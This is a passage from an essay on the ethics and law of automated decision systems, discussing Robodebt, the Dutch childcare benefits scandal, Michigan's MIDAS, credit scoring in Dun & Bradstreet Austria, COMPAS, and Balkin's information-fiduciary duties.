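This happens because honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among honest claimants produces more flags than a high detection rate among fraudulent ones. The program classifies about 95% of all claims correctly, but a program that never flagged anybody would classify 99% correctly. For even half the flags to be correct, the program could flag no more than about one honest claim in 110.

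The harm from the flags depends on how the office responds to them. Suppose each claimant receives £200 a week, and an officer takes six weeks to reach a file and two hours to investigate it. Suppose the officer recognises every fraud but wrongly finds fraud in 2% of honest claimants' files. The office could stop paying flagged claimants and investigate only those who complain, stop paying them and investigate them all, or keep paying them until the investigation is over. For the first option, assume that 40% of honest claimants complain.

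| | Stop, and wait for complaints | Stop, then investigate everyone | Investigate first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants left without money for six weeks | 4,950 | 4,950 | None |
| Honest claimants who lose the benefit for good | About 3,010 | 99 | 99 |
| Paid to flagged fraudulent claimants during those weeks | None | None | £1.08 million |
| Officers' time | At least 3,960 hours | 11,700 hours | 11,700 hours |

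The program and its error rate are the same in every column. Investigating first costs the office up to £1.08 million, some of which it may recover, and keeps about seven officers busy for a year. Stopping payment first withholds £5.94 million from honest people. Most of them get the money back, but someone who misses six weeks' rent can lose her home in the meantime.

A rule that forbade all harm would forbid every option, including switching the program off. Even when the office investigates first, 99 honest people lose their benefit. A more cautious program could still flag honest claimants, and the only sure way to prevent that is to flag nobody. The 1,000 fraudulent claims would then cost £10.4 million a year, and if the budget is fixed, each honest claimant would get about £105 less.

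### Robodebt

Under the scheme known as Robodebt, Australia's benefits agency presumed that claimants owed money instead of inquiring whether they did. A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes investigated the scheme, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview. Australians on benefits report their income every fortnight, and their payment depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The agency had long compared these reports with tax records. Before Robodebt, officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They contacted the claimant, and if necessary the employer, before deciding whether there was a debt.

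Under Robodebt, which began with pilots in 2015, a computer did most of this. When it found a discrepancy, it notified the claimant, who had to explain the difference online. If she did not, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the computer spread her earnings evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job. She truthfully reports no income for the other 13 fortnights and receives $500 in benefits for each. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, which the computer averages to $1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, the computer calculates that she should have received only $50 each time. It bills her for $5,850 that she doesn't owe, plus a 10% penalty.

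The danger came from choices officials made about how to use the computer, which did the arithmetic it was given. They treated the tax figure as right unless the claimant disproved it. They went back as far as five years, although the agency's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. They left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters to force people online. Ministers expected the wider package of measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, and most of that depended on removing human officers from the work.

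Officials also had warnings. In 2014, the agency's own analysis found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the debts officers calculated by hand, according to a government summary of the commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Government lawyers advised the same year that averaging might not be lawful. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of people did not respond, so the agency could expect to use averaging on most people. The proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and claimed that the way the agency assessed income would not change.

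By late January 2017, the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the system. Some did owe money but could not find out how much or why, which was procedurally unfair even where the outcome was partly right. Others proved, after weeks of stress, that they owed nothing. The commission knew of several people who died by suicide after the scheme raised debts against them.

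Appeals corrected individual cases but not the scheme. Tribunal members set aside a number of debts because averaging could not prove them. The agency followed the tribunal's order in each case but ignored its reasoning, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish these decisions. Averaging continued until November 2019, when a Federal Court case forced the government to end it.

The government then refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. A first class action settled for $112 million, as the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes. After the royal commission uncovered new evidence, the claimants reopened the case. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach approved a new settlement and called the scheme a "fiasco in public administration". The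 new settlement adds $475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

The consequences for officials were milder. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* names two officials who engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading another department in 2015 and the other by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission did not refer either for prosecution, because key admissions they made to it are not admissible in a criminal trial.

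### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays parents a childcare benefit in advance and checks later whether they qualified. From 2013 it used a program that scored applications for the risk of error or fraud and sent those with the highest scores to officials. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that these officials received no explanation of why an application scored high. The program also treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, which the Dutch data protection authority found unlawful and discriminatory.

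A person reviewed these files, so the machine did not decide on its own. Most of the damage came from what the officials did next. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill, and if they could not prove they had paid their full share, the tax administration reclaimed the entire benefit. A family that received €9,000 and could not account for €500 might have to repay all of it. Officials also labelled many parents as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and refused them affordable repayment plans. In some investigations, a separate anti-fraud team stopped payments to everyone who used a suspected childminding agency before checking individual families.

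In its report *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a parliamentary inquiry criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the administrative courts, which had upheld the tax office's all-or-nothing demands for years. A right to human review was therefore of little use to a parent whose judge applied the same harsh rule.

The government resigned in January 2021. It promised each wronged parent at least €30,000 and relief from public debts, and it has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. The non-delegation rule would not have prevented this scandal, because people already made the decisions that ruined families. Removing nationality from the program would have changed which parents came under suspicion, but anyone suspected would still have faced the same demands.

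### Michigan's fraud program

MIDAS, the program Michigan used to accuse unemployed people of fraud, went further than the Dutch system because it could issue a fraud finding without human involvement. It sent out questionnaires when claims didn't match employers' records. According to claimants in the federal lawsuit *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, it also spread earnings evenly across the weeks of a quarter, which produces false discrepancies, as Robodebt's averaging did.

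Officials chose to treat silence as evidence of fraud, though they gave people only about ten days to answer, and they set penalties of up to four times the disputed benefits. Fraud requires intent, which a mismatch between two records cannot show, so the state was punishing people for something the program could not detect.

Michigan's program accused roughly 40,000 people of unemployment fraud between October 2013 and August 2015, and nearly all the accusations that no person had reviewed were wrong. The state refunded about $21 million. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), its supreme court allowed people to seek damages for violations of their constitutional right to due process, and the state then agreed to a $20 million settlement. Repaying the money later does not undo the harm to someone who spent years with a fraud finding against her and no tax refund to help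 pay the rent.

### When the public and the individual pull apart

The three agencies harmed the people they were meant to serve. Hedlund and Persson consider a harder case, in which serving each person well may harm the public. They apply their rewritten laws to someone developing a recommender algorithm, a program that chooses posts, videos or search results to suit each person.

Some writers argue that democratic debate needs some common ground, and that recommender algorithms damage democracy, and so harm humanity, by giving people very different pictures of the world. They conclude that the developer must ensure that the algorithm gives the same recommendations to everyone who makes the same search. A person who loses personalized results may also be harmed, but these writers put the duty to humanity first.

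They also think the conflict is smaller than it looks. Someone who sees only what she already agrees with is pleased today but loses in the long run, as people did with Asimov's lying robot. They admit that she might lose confidence in the whole digital infrastructure, which would also be bad for democracy. They answer that she may trust a developer known to put the public first, but concede that this is not a very strong claim, because people tend to be self-interested and short-sighted.

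Hedlund and Persson conclude that the laws work "pretty well" here, with two adjustments. The algorithm should obey only authorised people, and its developer should stop it from adapting in ways she did not intend, such as promoting views that rank some groups of people as inferior. But their conclusion depends largely on their assumptions. How far recommender algorithms divide people is a disputed empirical question. The duty is also too broad as they word it, because people who search for "pharmacy" in Lund and in Sydney need different answers. Limiting it to political subjects would help, though the developer would then decide what counts as political and what millions of people read in common.

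A ranking also doesn't account for the size of gains and losses. If the public always comes first, a small public gain could justify a heavy loss to a few people. Robodebt's ministers appealed to the public's interest when they defended the scheme as a way to recover taxpayers' money from people who did not deserve it. Hedlund and Persson could rightly reply that a budget saving is far from protecting humanity, but then their highest law applies only to very large harms and doesn't cover most conflicts between a benefits claimant and the public.

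### The cost of refusing a better system

Asimov's first law also covers harm by inaction. Clarke recounts Asimov's first robot story, in which a robot snatches a girl out of the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. If the robot had refused to take any risk of hurting her, she would have died.

An organisation can also do harm by refusing a better system. Radiologists in the Swedish screening trial found more cancers with AI than without it. A hospital that rejected such a system for fear of machine errors would diagnose some women's cancers later. This harm is easy to ignore because those women would probably never know about it, whereas a woman whose cancer a machine missed has someone to sue.

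Many people think it is worse to cause harm than to fail to prevent it. This distinction matters less for an organisation that is already making the decisions. A benefits office that keeps its clerks instead of using a program is still acting when it refuses claims, and it has chosen the clerks' error rate over the program's.

However, the harm done by rejecting a system does not justify adopting one at once. Suppose an office's clerks wrongly refuse 3,000 honest claims a year. A new program would probably refuse only 2,000, but it has a 20% chance of a hidden fault that would make it refuse 10,000. Adopting it immediately would lead to an average of 3,600 wrongful refusals a year, which is worse than keeping the clerks. If the office first tests the program for three months on copies of real claims, and adopts it only if the test finds no fault, it can expect 2,400 wrongful refusals in the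 first year and 2,200 a year after that, provided the test reliably reveals the fault.

Testing helps only if someone acts on the results. The Australian agency tested Robodebt and learned how few people responded, but the head of the department never received a written brief on the pilot. The royal commission could not tell whether she had heard the results orally or whether her staff were afraid to bring her bad news.

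A rule against causing harm through inaction also needs a limit. If developers had to prevent every harm their algorithms could conceivably prevent, a firm that sells loan software would be responsible for every applicant it could have warned about a dishonest builder. It is more reasonable to apply this duty only to the people an organisation already makes decisions about.

### A ban, a limit or a duty to repair

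If the rule bans all harmful outcomes, no organisation can follow it, because both using the benefits program and switching it off would harm someone. But an absolute ban makes sense for wrongs that an organisation can always avoid, such as an office demanding money without giving reasons or hiding its telephone number, or a bank exploiting a tired customer. Although an office can't guarantee that every letter arrives, it can avoid declaring someone a debtor merely because she hasn't replied.

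A limit on risk is more workable for wrong outcomes. The office might require that no more than one honest claimant in 1,000 wrongly loses her benefit in a year. In the example, investigating first just meets this limit, with 99 errors among 99,000 honest claimants, while waiting for complaints leads to about thirty times as many errors as the limit allows. The office can test a program against the limit before adopting it, and an outside auditor can check afterwards whether the program meets it.

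The limit, like a right to a calibrated program, has to hold for each group that might bear more than its share of the errors. Suppose 10,000 of the honest claimants are immigrants, and 60 of the 99 errors fall on them. The office meets its overall limit, but an honest immigrant is almost 14 times as likely to lose her benefit as an honest claimant who is not an immigrant. The people who bear the risk should also have some say in where the limit is set.

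Someone also has to be able to estimate the risk. Hedlund and Persson imagine superintelligent machines that are conscious or convincingly act conscious, and conclude that duties on developers would not be enough to keep people safe. They suggest adding a precautionary principle, under which regulators restrict or forbid some uses in advance because of what might go wrong. They admit that this is difficult for systems that adapt in unforeseeable ways. The risk is much easier to estimate in a benefits program, because the office can count its errors.

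Even a strict limit leaves 99 people wrongly without their benefit. A duty to prevent and repair would require the office to take reasonable precautions, look for the people it has harmed, and restore what they lost. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended several such precautions. It said that wherever government automates decisions, people should have a clear path to review, the department's website should explain the process in plain language, and the rules and algorithms should be published so that independent experts can examine them. An expert who saw Robodebt's averaging rule could have found its flaw by testing it on one person who worked for half the year. The commission also suggested that a public body should monitor and audit such systems for fairness, bias and ease of use.

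This duty is limited because repair comes late and is seldom complete. Australia stopped averaging in 2019, and the court approved the additional compensation in June 2026. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* reports that the scheme affected more than 440,000 people. Split equally among them, $475 million would be less than $1,100 each, and no payment can repair a suicide. If the rule required only repair, an agency could also treat compensation as a running cost and continue the harm, especially when few victims claim it.

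For this reason, the duty to look for victims matters as much as the duty to pay them. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) told people they would get no compensation unless they registered by 6 March 2026. A court needs a deadline to divide a fixed sum, but this again puts the burden on people to answer a letter, and most people in the scheme's pilot had not answered.

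## Do users' rights come before producers' rights?

The roofer may suspect that the bank's program has wronged him, but he can't find out unless someone tells him how it treated his deposits. The software firm may regard that information as its property. The priority rule would settle this in users' favour, but its supporters still have to say how much priority users should get and who counts as a user.

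### What each side can claim

People subject to a decision system have four main rights: explanation, contesting a decision, privacy, and exit. Privacy limits who may collect and use facts about them, and exit lets them leave and deal with someone else. Exit is of little use to a benefits claimant, who has only one benefits office, or to someone whose data is held by a scoring company she has never dealt with.

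Producers have rights too. EU law protects information as a trade secret if people in the field don't generally know it, its secrecy gives it commercial value, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Copyright protects a program's code from copying, though not the ideas behind it. Freedom of contract lets a firm choose its customers and terms. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also recognises a freedom to conduct a business, so a producer can cite a fundamental right of its own.

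A firm has no right to the profit it hopes to make. If customers avoid a firm because they dislike its secrecy, the firm loses money, but nobody has violated its rights. The priority rule applies only when users and producers each have a right and cannot both exercise their rights in full.

### Always, usually or case by case

The rule has at least three readings. On the absolute reading, users' rights always win. On the presumption reading, they win unless the producer shows strong cause for an exception. On the balancing reading, neither side has priority, and a court weighs their rights in each case.

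Suppose a court could measure both sides' losses on one scale. Let *U* be the user's loss if the information stays secret, and *P* the producer's loss if it comes out. Under the balancing reading, the court orders disclosure when *U* > *P*. Under the presumption reading, it orders disclosure unless *P* > *k* × *U*, where *k* is greater than 1 and reflects how strong the producer's case must be. Under the absolute reading, it orders disclosure regardless of *P*. If *U* is 4, *P* is 6 and *k* is 2, the court orders disclosure under the absolute and presumption readings but not under the balancing reading.

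Courts have no scale for weighing users' rights against producers' rights, so it matters more who has to prove what. The producer knows best what its secret is worth. If it offers no evidence, it loses under a presumption in favor of users, whereas a court that balances the two rights may have to guess the secret's worth.

### A phone contract in Vienna

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a phone company refused a €10-a-month mobile contract to a woman called CK in the court papers. It refused because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. CK asked how she had been scored, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain.

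Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling CK anything more. It treated its method of calculation and its exact data sources as secret, according to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. It had told her only that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already complied, although the company had told CK nothing new. CK challenged the council's decision in court.

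The Vienna administrative court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to tell CK. The expert listed the personal data used, the formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to list scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the answer. She had good reason to check, because the information the company had given her showed very good credit, yet the company had found her unfit for a €10 contract in its actual assessment.

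| Reading | What Dun & Bradstreet would have to do | What CK would get |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Disclose, whatever the cost to its business | Everything she needs to understand and check her score, including the formula if necessary |
| Presumption | Prove, item by item, that disclosure would do it serious harm | Every item for which it fails to prove this |
| Balancing | Give the disputed information to a court or regulator | As much as the court or regulator finds proportionate |

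The Court first decided that an explanation of the company's actual procedure and principles must be concise and intelligible. Giving CK a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. The company also had to explain why its actual assessment differed from the result it had given her.

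This makes the conflict smaller than it first appears, because the formula that a scoring company most wants to hide is a poor explanation for most people. But CK, or an expert acting for her, might still need the formula to show that a simple explanation is false.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that in such cases a company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the competent regulator or court, which weighs the rights on both sides and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian statute generally denied people access whenever it would endanger a trade secret. The Court held that EU law does not allow this, because the rights must be balanced case by case and a member state cannot decide the result in advance. As the trademark and patent adviser Diogo Antunes wrote in *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring* (2025), laws that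 automatically put trade secrets ahead of access should be revised.

The ruling fits the balancing reading, but with a minimum for the user that the producer's interests cannot override. The GDPR says that protecting trade secrets should not lead to a refusal of all information, and any restriction has to be necessary and proportionate. That wording leans towards a presumption for the user. The absolute reading does not fit the ruling, because the Court repeated that data protection is not an absolute right. An Austrian statute that always favoured the applicant would presumably have failed for the same reason as the one that favoured the company.

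Balancing these rights takes time. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the judgment in Luxembourg, and the case then had to go back to Vienna. Few people would pursue a case over a €10 phone contract for that long, so a company that wrongly claims trade secrecy will usually get away with it unless a regulator acts.

### Two American disputes

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let the maker of a program called COMPAS keep its method secret. Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received scores from COMPAS, which compares a defendant with a large group of offenders and rates the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Loomis scored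 as high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the scores as one reason for ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

Northpointe, the program's producer, would not reveal how it weighted the factors. Loomis argued that this violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information. The court replied that he could see the scores and check the 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how often the police had arrested him. He could also argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong. The sentencing judge knew no more about the weights than Loomis did, and said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores.

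Checking the answers is useful, but it would not reveal a bad formula. If a program gives too much weight to a first arrest at 15, a defendant can confirm that he was 15 and still not know that this is what counted against him. The secrecy of the method also hampered the court, because the two sides disagreed about how COMPAS took account of a defendant's sex and could not settle the question. The court still concluded that using sex made the scores more accurate.

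The court did limit the program's use. Judges may not rely on the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Each report must include warnings that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, that some studies suggest the program classifies too many minority offenders as high risk, and that nobody had yet tested it on Wisconsin's population. The warning about secrecy gives judges a reason to be careful, but they can't learn from it whether a score is likely to be too high or too low.

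None of the three readings fits this outcome. Under any of them, Northpointe would have had to give way, or the court would at least have had to weigh the company's interest. The court considered only whether the sentencing was fair without disclosure, not how much disclosure would have harmed the company.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas found a way to avoid the conflict. Houston's schools used a program from the software company SAS to rate teachers by comparing their pupils' progress in standardised tests with the state average. From 2012 to 2014, pupils' performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and between 20% and 25% of them left each year for three years in a row.

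SAS kept its program secret from both the teachers and the district. The district did not audit the scores, and it admitted that no teacher could reproduce her own. An expert with far more access than any teacher could not reproduce the scores either. When someone found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it. Recalculating one score meant paying to run the whole analysis again, which might change other teachers' scores.

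The judge compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. A higher court had overturned those dismissals because the laboratory's samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. The district replied that the Constitution did not empower teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. The judge agreed, but said the secrets did not entitle the district to violate its employees' rights. He wrote that if a public body's use of a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact".

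In many cases this is a better solution than forcing disclosure, because a company's right to keep its formula secret doesn't entitle it to have other people rely on that formula. SAS could keep its secret and lose a customer, and the district could look for a program it could explain. But the judge was deciding only whether the claim could go to trial, and he rejected the teachers' other arguments, including the claim that the scores were too crude to be rational. The constitutional right he relied on binds public bodies, so the roofer could not use it against his bank even if the bank were in Texas.

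The two American courts also disagreed less than their results suggest. In Wisconsin the score was one factor among several, and the judge said it had made no difference. The Houston district said the same about its scores, but its policies were designed to remove teachers who scored badly, so the Houston judge did not believe it. As in SCHUFA, which concerned credit scores, the outcomes depended on how heavily people relied on the score.

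### Balkin's three duties

Balkin gives companies duties instead of ranking users' rights above theirs. The first, he writes on Balkinization, is good faith towards end-users, clients and customers, because businesses that run algorithms are "information fiduciaries". *A Grand Bargain to Make Tech Companies Trustworthy* describes a fiduciary as someone obliged to act in a trustworthy way in another's interest, such as a manager of other people's money. Doctors and lawyers already owe such duties for what they learn about their patients and clients, and Balkin argues that Facebook and Google should too.

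Balkin later divided the idea into duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty. At the bank, confidentiality would forbid selling the roofer's account history, and care would require keeping it secure. Loyalty would forbid exploiting his habit of accepting loans late at night. This duty goes further than the priority rule, which applies only when rights conflict, because a loyal bank must consider the roofer's interests even where he has no right to assert. Balkin also wants the duties to follow the data. If the bank sends the roofer's records to the software firm, the firm would owe him the same duties. Without that extension, the duties would not apply to the producer.

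The second duty covers private businesses that are not information fiduciaries, which still owe duties to the general public. CK, for example, was not Dun & Bradstreet's customer, so she would probably have to rely on this duty rather than on the duty of loyalty.

Balkin's third law sets out the main public duty, which is to avoid being an "algorithmic nuisance". A business may not use its advantages in information, monitoring and computing power to push the costs of its activities onto others. Suppose a scoring company could check its records properly for £200,000 a year but doesn't, and its mistakes cost 2,000 people £300 each, or £600,000 in total. If the law made the company pay for those losses, it would have a reason to check the records.

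Balkin compares this to pollution rather than to intentional discrimination, because nobody at the company needs to wish anyone harm. Some of the harm is hard to measure in money. A review of Balkin's work, published in the legal scholarship journal Jotwell, describes how people may feel pressure to "conform their lives to the requirements of the algorithm". The roofer might give up his business for a salaried job he likes less, to make his income look regular.

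The comparison has a limit, because Balkin forbids only "socially unjustified" pollution and correct refusals impose costs too. An applicant who would never have repaid a loan loses the use of the money, but the bank hasn't wronged him by declining. Somebody therefore has to decide which costs a business may fairly leave with others, and calling a cost a "nuisance" doesn't settle that. Balkin derives companies' obligations of transparency, due process and accountability from these duties. On his view, CK should get an explanation because she needs it to detect disloyalty or to obtain a remedy for a cost the company has pushed onto her.

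### Loyalty to shareholders

Khan and Pozen (2019) make the best-known criticism of Balkin's proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*. A company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders. If a social network earns its money by watching users and selling access to them, serving users loyally will cost the shareholders money, and the directors cannot be fully loyal to both. A doctor rarely has this problem to the same degree, since her income doesn't normally depend on exposing her patients.

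LPE Project's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, which sides with Balkin, quotes the critics' conclusion that the proposal could cure "at most a small fraction" of the problems with online platforms. They argue that even this would require undercutting directors' duties to shareholders, undermining basic principles of fiduciary law, or both. In *Radical Skepticism About Information Fiduciaries*, law professor Tamara Piety agrees that the proposal's supporters are vague about how to reconcile loyalty to users with loyalty to shareholders. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* notes that other critics call the idea incompatible with the corporate law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated.

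Balkin replied in 2020 that directors owe shareholders loyalty only within the law. A carmaker's directors may not leave out the brakes to raise profits, and no shareholder can complain that the directors obeyed a safety rule. If a statute gave companies a duty of loyalty to users, directors would have to obey it too.

This answers the legal objection but not the practical one, because directors who would earn more by breaking a duty have a motive to interpret it narrowly. If exploiting tired customers earns a bank £10 million and the bank has a 20% chance of getting caught, the penalty has to exceed £50 million for exploitation to lose money on average. "Loyalty" is also much vaguer than "brakes", so a company can more easily persuade itself that it has complied.

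Khan and Pozen also fear that the proposal will make people complacent about the platforms' size and about business models that depend on surveillance. That political prediction may or may not prove right. A government can still break up a company or ban a practice after imposing a duty of loyalty, but a legislature that has just imposed one may feel that it has dealt with the problem.

### Power, consent and stakes

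People who put users' rights first usually begin with producers' greater power and knowledge. Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues (2026), in *Personal Data as a Human Right*, argue that companies can observe and classify people who can't observe them in return. The bank can compare the roofer with thousands of other borrowers, while he knows only his own case. This is a good reason to make the producer prove its need for secrecy, since it has the evidence, but it doesn't show that users' rights should prevail even when the producer proves that need.

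The answer also depends on who the user is. If two programmers write a scoring program and license it to a large bank, the bank is their customer and might call itself the user. A rule that put all users before all producers would favour the much stronger party, and could force the programmers to hand over their only valuable asset.

The argument from consent is similar. Alvarez-Pallete and colleagues point out that companies offer take-it-or-leave-it terms, with privacy notices that few people can evaluate. They therefore want a "rights-first baseline" that does not depend on consent alone, although they allow some exceptions. The argument is strongest for someone like CK, who never agreed to deal with Dun & Bradstreet, and weaker for a business customer with a lawyer and several suppliers to choose from.

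A person may lose a home or a job where the company loses some revenue, but sometimes the company seems to have more at stake. CK lost only a phone contract, while the company's formula may be worth millions. If a court compares one person's loss with the value of the whole formula, the company will win nearly every time. Suppose a faulty formula costs 200,000 people €50 each, and its secrecy is worth €5 million to its owner. Together those people lose €10 million, but a court hearing one person's case weighs €50 against €5 million. To balance the two sides fairly, a court has to count everyone the secret affects, which is difficult in a single lawsuit.

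### What disclosure would cost producers

The main argument against putting users' rights first is that firms will build fewer good programs if rivals can copy them. Suppose a scoring program costs a firm £2 million to build. The firm expects to earn £3 million if the formula stays secret, but only £1.5 million if competitors learn it. It wouldn't build the program under a rule that always exposed formulas. If it only had to explain individual decisions, and that reduced its earnings by 5%, it would still earn £2.85 million and go ahead. The objection is therefore much stronger against publishing formulas than against giving explanations.

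Explanations can reveal the formula, though. If a program adds up ten weighted factors and a constant, a rival could usually calculate the ten weights and the constant from the exact data and scores of 11 sufficiently different applicants. The Vienna expert's list of other people's scores could therefore have been valuable to a competitor, and it would also have raised a privacy problem for those people. Showing such a list only to a court and its expert largely avoids both problems.

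Producers also fear that applicants will game rules they know. Suppose 800 of 1,000 loan applicants would repay, and a program approves anyone who applies from a computer instead of a phone. At first, 560 of the good borrowers and 40 of the bad ones use a computer, so about 7% of approved applicants default. Then the rule becomes public, and half of the remaining applicants in each group switch to a computer. The program now approves 680 good borrowers and 120 bad ones, and 15% default.

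But the program relied on something that has little to do with repaying a loan. If it had relied on applicants' debts, people who learned the rule and paid off their debts would have become more likely to repay, and disclosure would have helped the bank. So the fear that people will game a rule is sometimes a sign that the rule is poor. The fear is more justified in fraud detection, where a benefits office would help fraudsters avoid investigation if it published everything that triggers one. Even there, an official can usually tell a claimant afterwards what she is suspected of doing wrong.

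These arguments support a presumption better than either alternative. Producers have legitimate interests that an absolute rule would ignore, but those interests mostly concern the formula. The roofer mostly needs to know which facts counted against him and how to correct them. A court could require that much explanation in every case and make the firm prove its objection to disclosing anything more. If even the basic explanation would reveal the secret, the Houston solution would let the firm keep it but require the bank to stop using the program for decisions like his.

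### When the user is a landlord

None of the people who complained in these disputes was the producer's customer. The phone company bought CK's score, Wisconsin's corrections department chose COMPAS, and the school district licensed the program from SAS. If "user" means the customer, a rule that puts users before producers would not have helped any of the people who complained.

Tenant screening illustrates the problem. Suppose a landlord pays a company to predict which applicants will fail to pay the rent. The company produces the system, the landlord uses it, and the applicant is an affected person. The priority rule ranks the landlord above the company but does not cover the applicant. Loyalty to clients could even make her position worse, because a company that is perfectly loyal to the landlord will help him avoid every risk that isn't worth it to him.

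Suppose a tenant who stops paying costs the landlord £3,000, and turning away a good tenant costs him £250 in lost rent before he finds another. If *p* is the chance that an applicant will stop paying, he does better to refuse her when

*p* × £3,000 > (1 − *p*) × £250

which means whenever *p* is above about 8%. He would turn away someone with an 85% chance of being a good tenant. Now suppose that a wrongful refusal also costs a good applicant £1,000 in temporary accommodation and further searching. If he had to count that loss as well, he would refuse only applicants whose risk was above about 29%. The people between those two figures are paying for his safety, which is close to what Balkin means by a nuisance.

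That doesn't prove the landlord must accept all of them. A person who lets out one room may be unable to afford a £3,000 loss, and she has rights over her own home. Society could also share the risk by insuring landlords against unpaid rent, a solution we wouldn't find by ranking rights. But the applicant should at least be able to see the information the company reported about her, correct any errors and learn why it affected the decision. These rights barely harm the landlord, who gains nothing by refusing an applicant because the company has confused her with someone of the same name.

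A lawyer owes her client loyalty but may not lie to the court to help him. Similarly, a screening company could serve the landlord faithfully and still owe the applicant accuracy and an explanation.

The applicant's rights also have limits. Her file may contain a complaint from a former neighbour who is afraid of her, and full access would reveal the neighbour's name. The priority rule doesn't determine which woman's rights come first, since neither is a producer or a customer of the company. The Court of Justice of the European Union tells companies in such conflicts to look for a way of sharing the data that doesn't infringe other people's rights. Here the company could tell the applicant what the complaint alleged and when it was made, without saying who made it.
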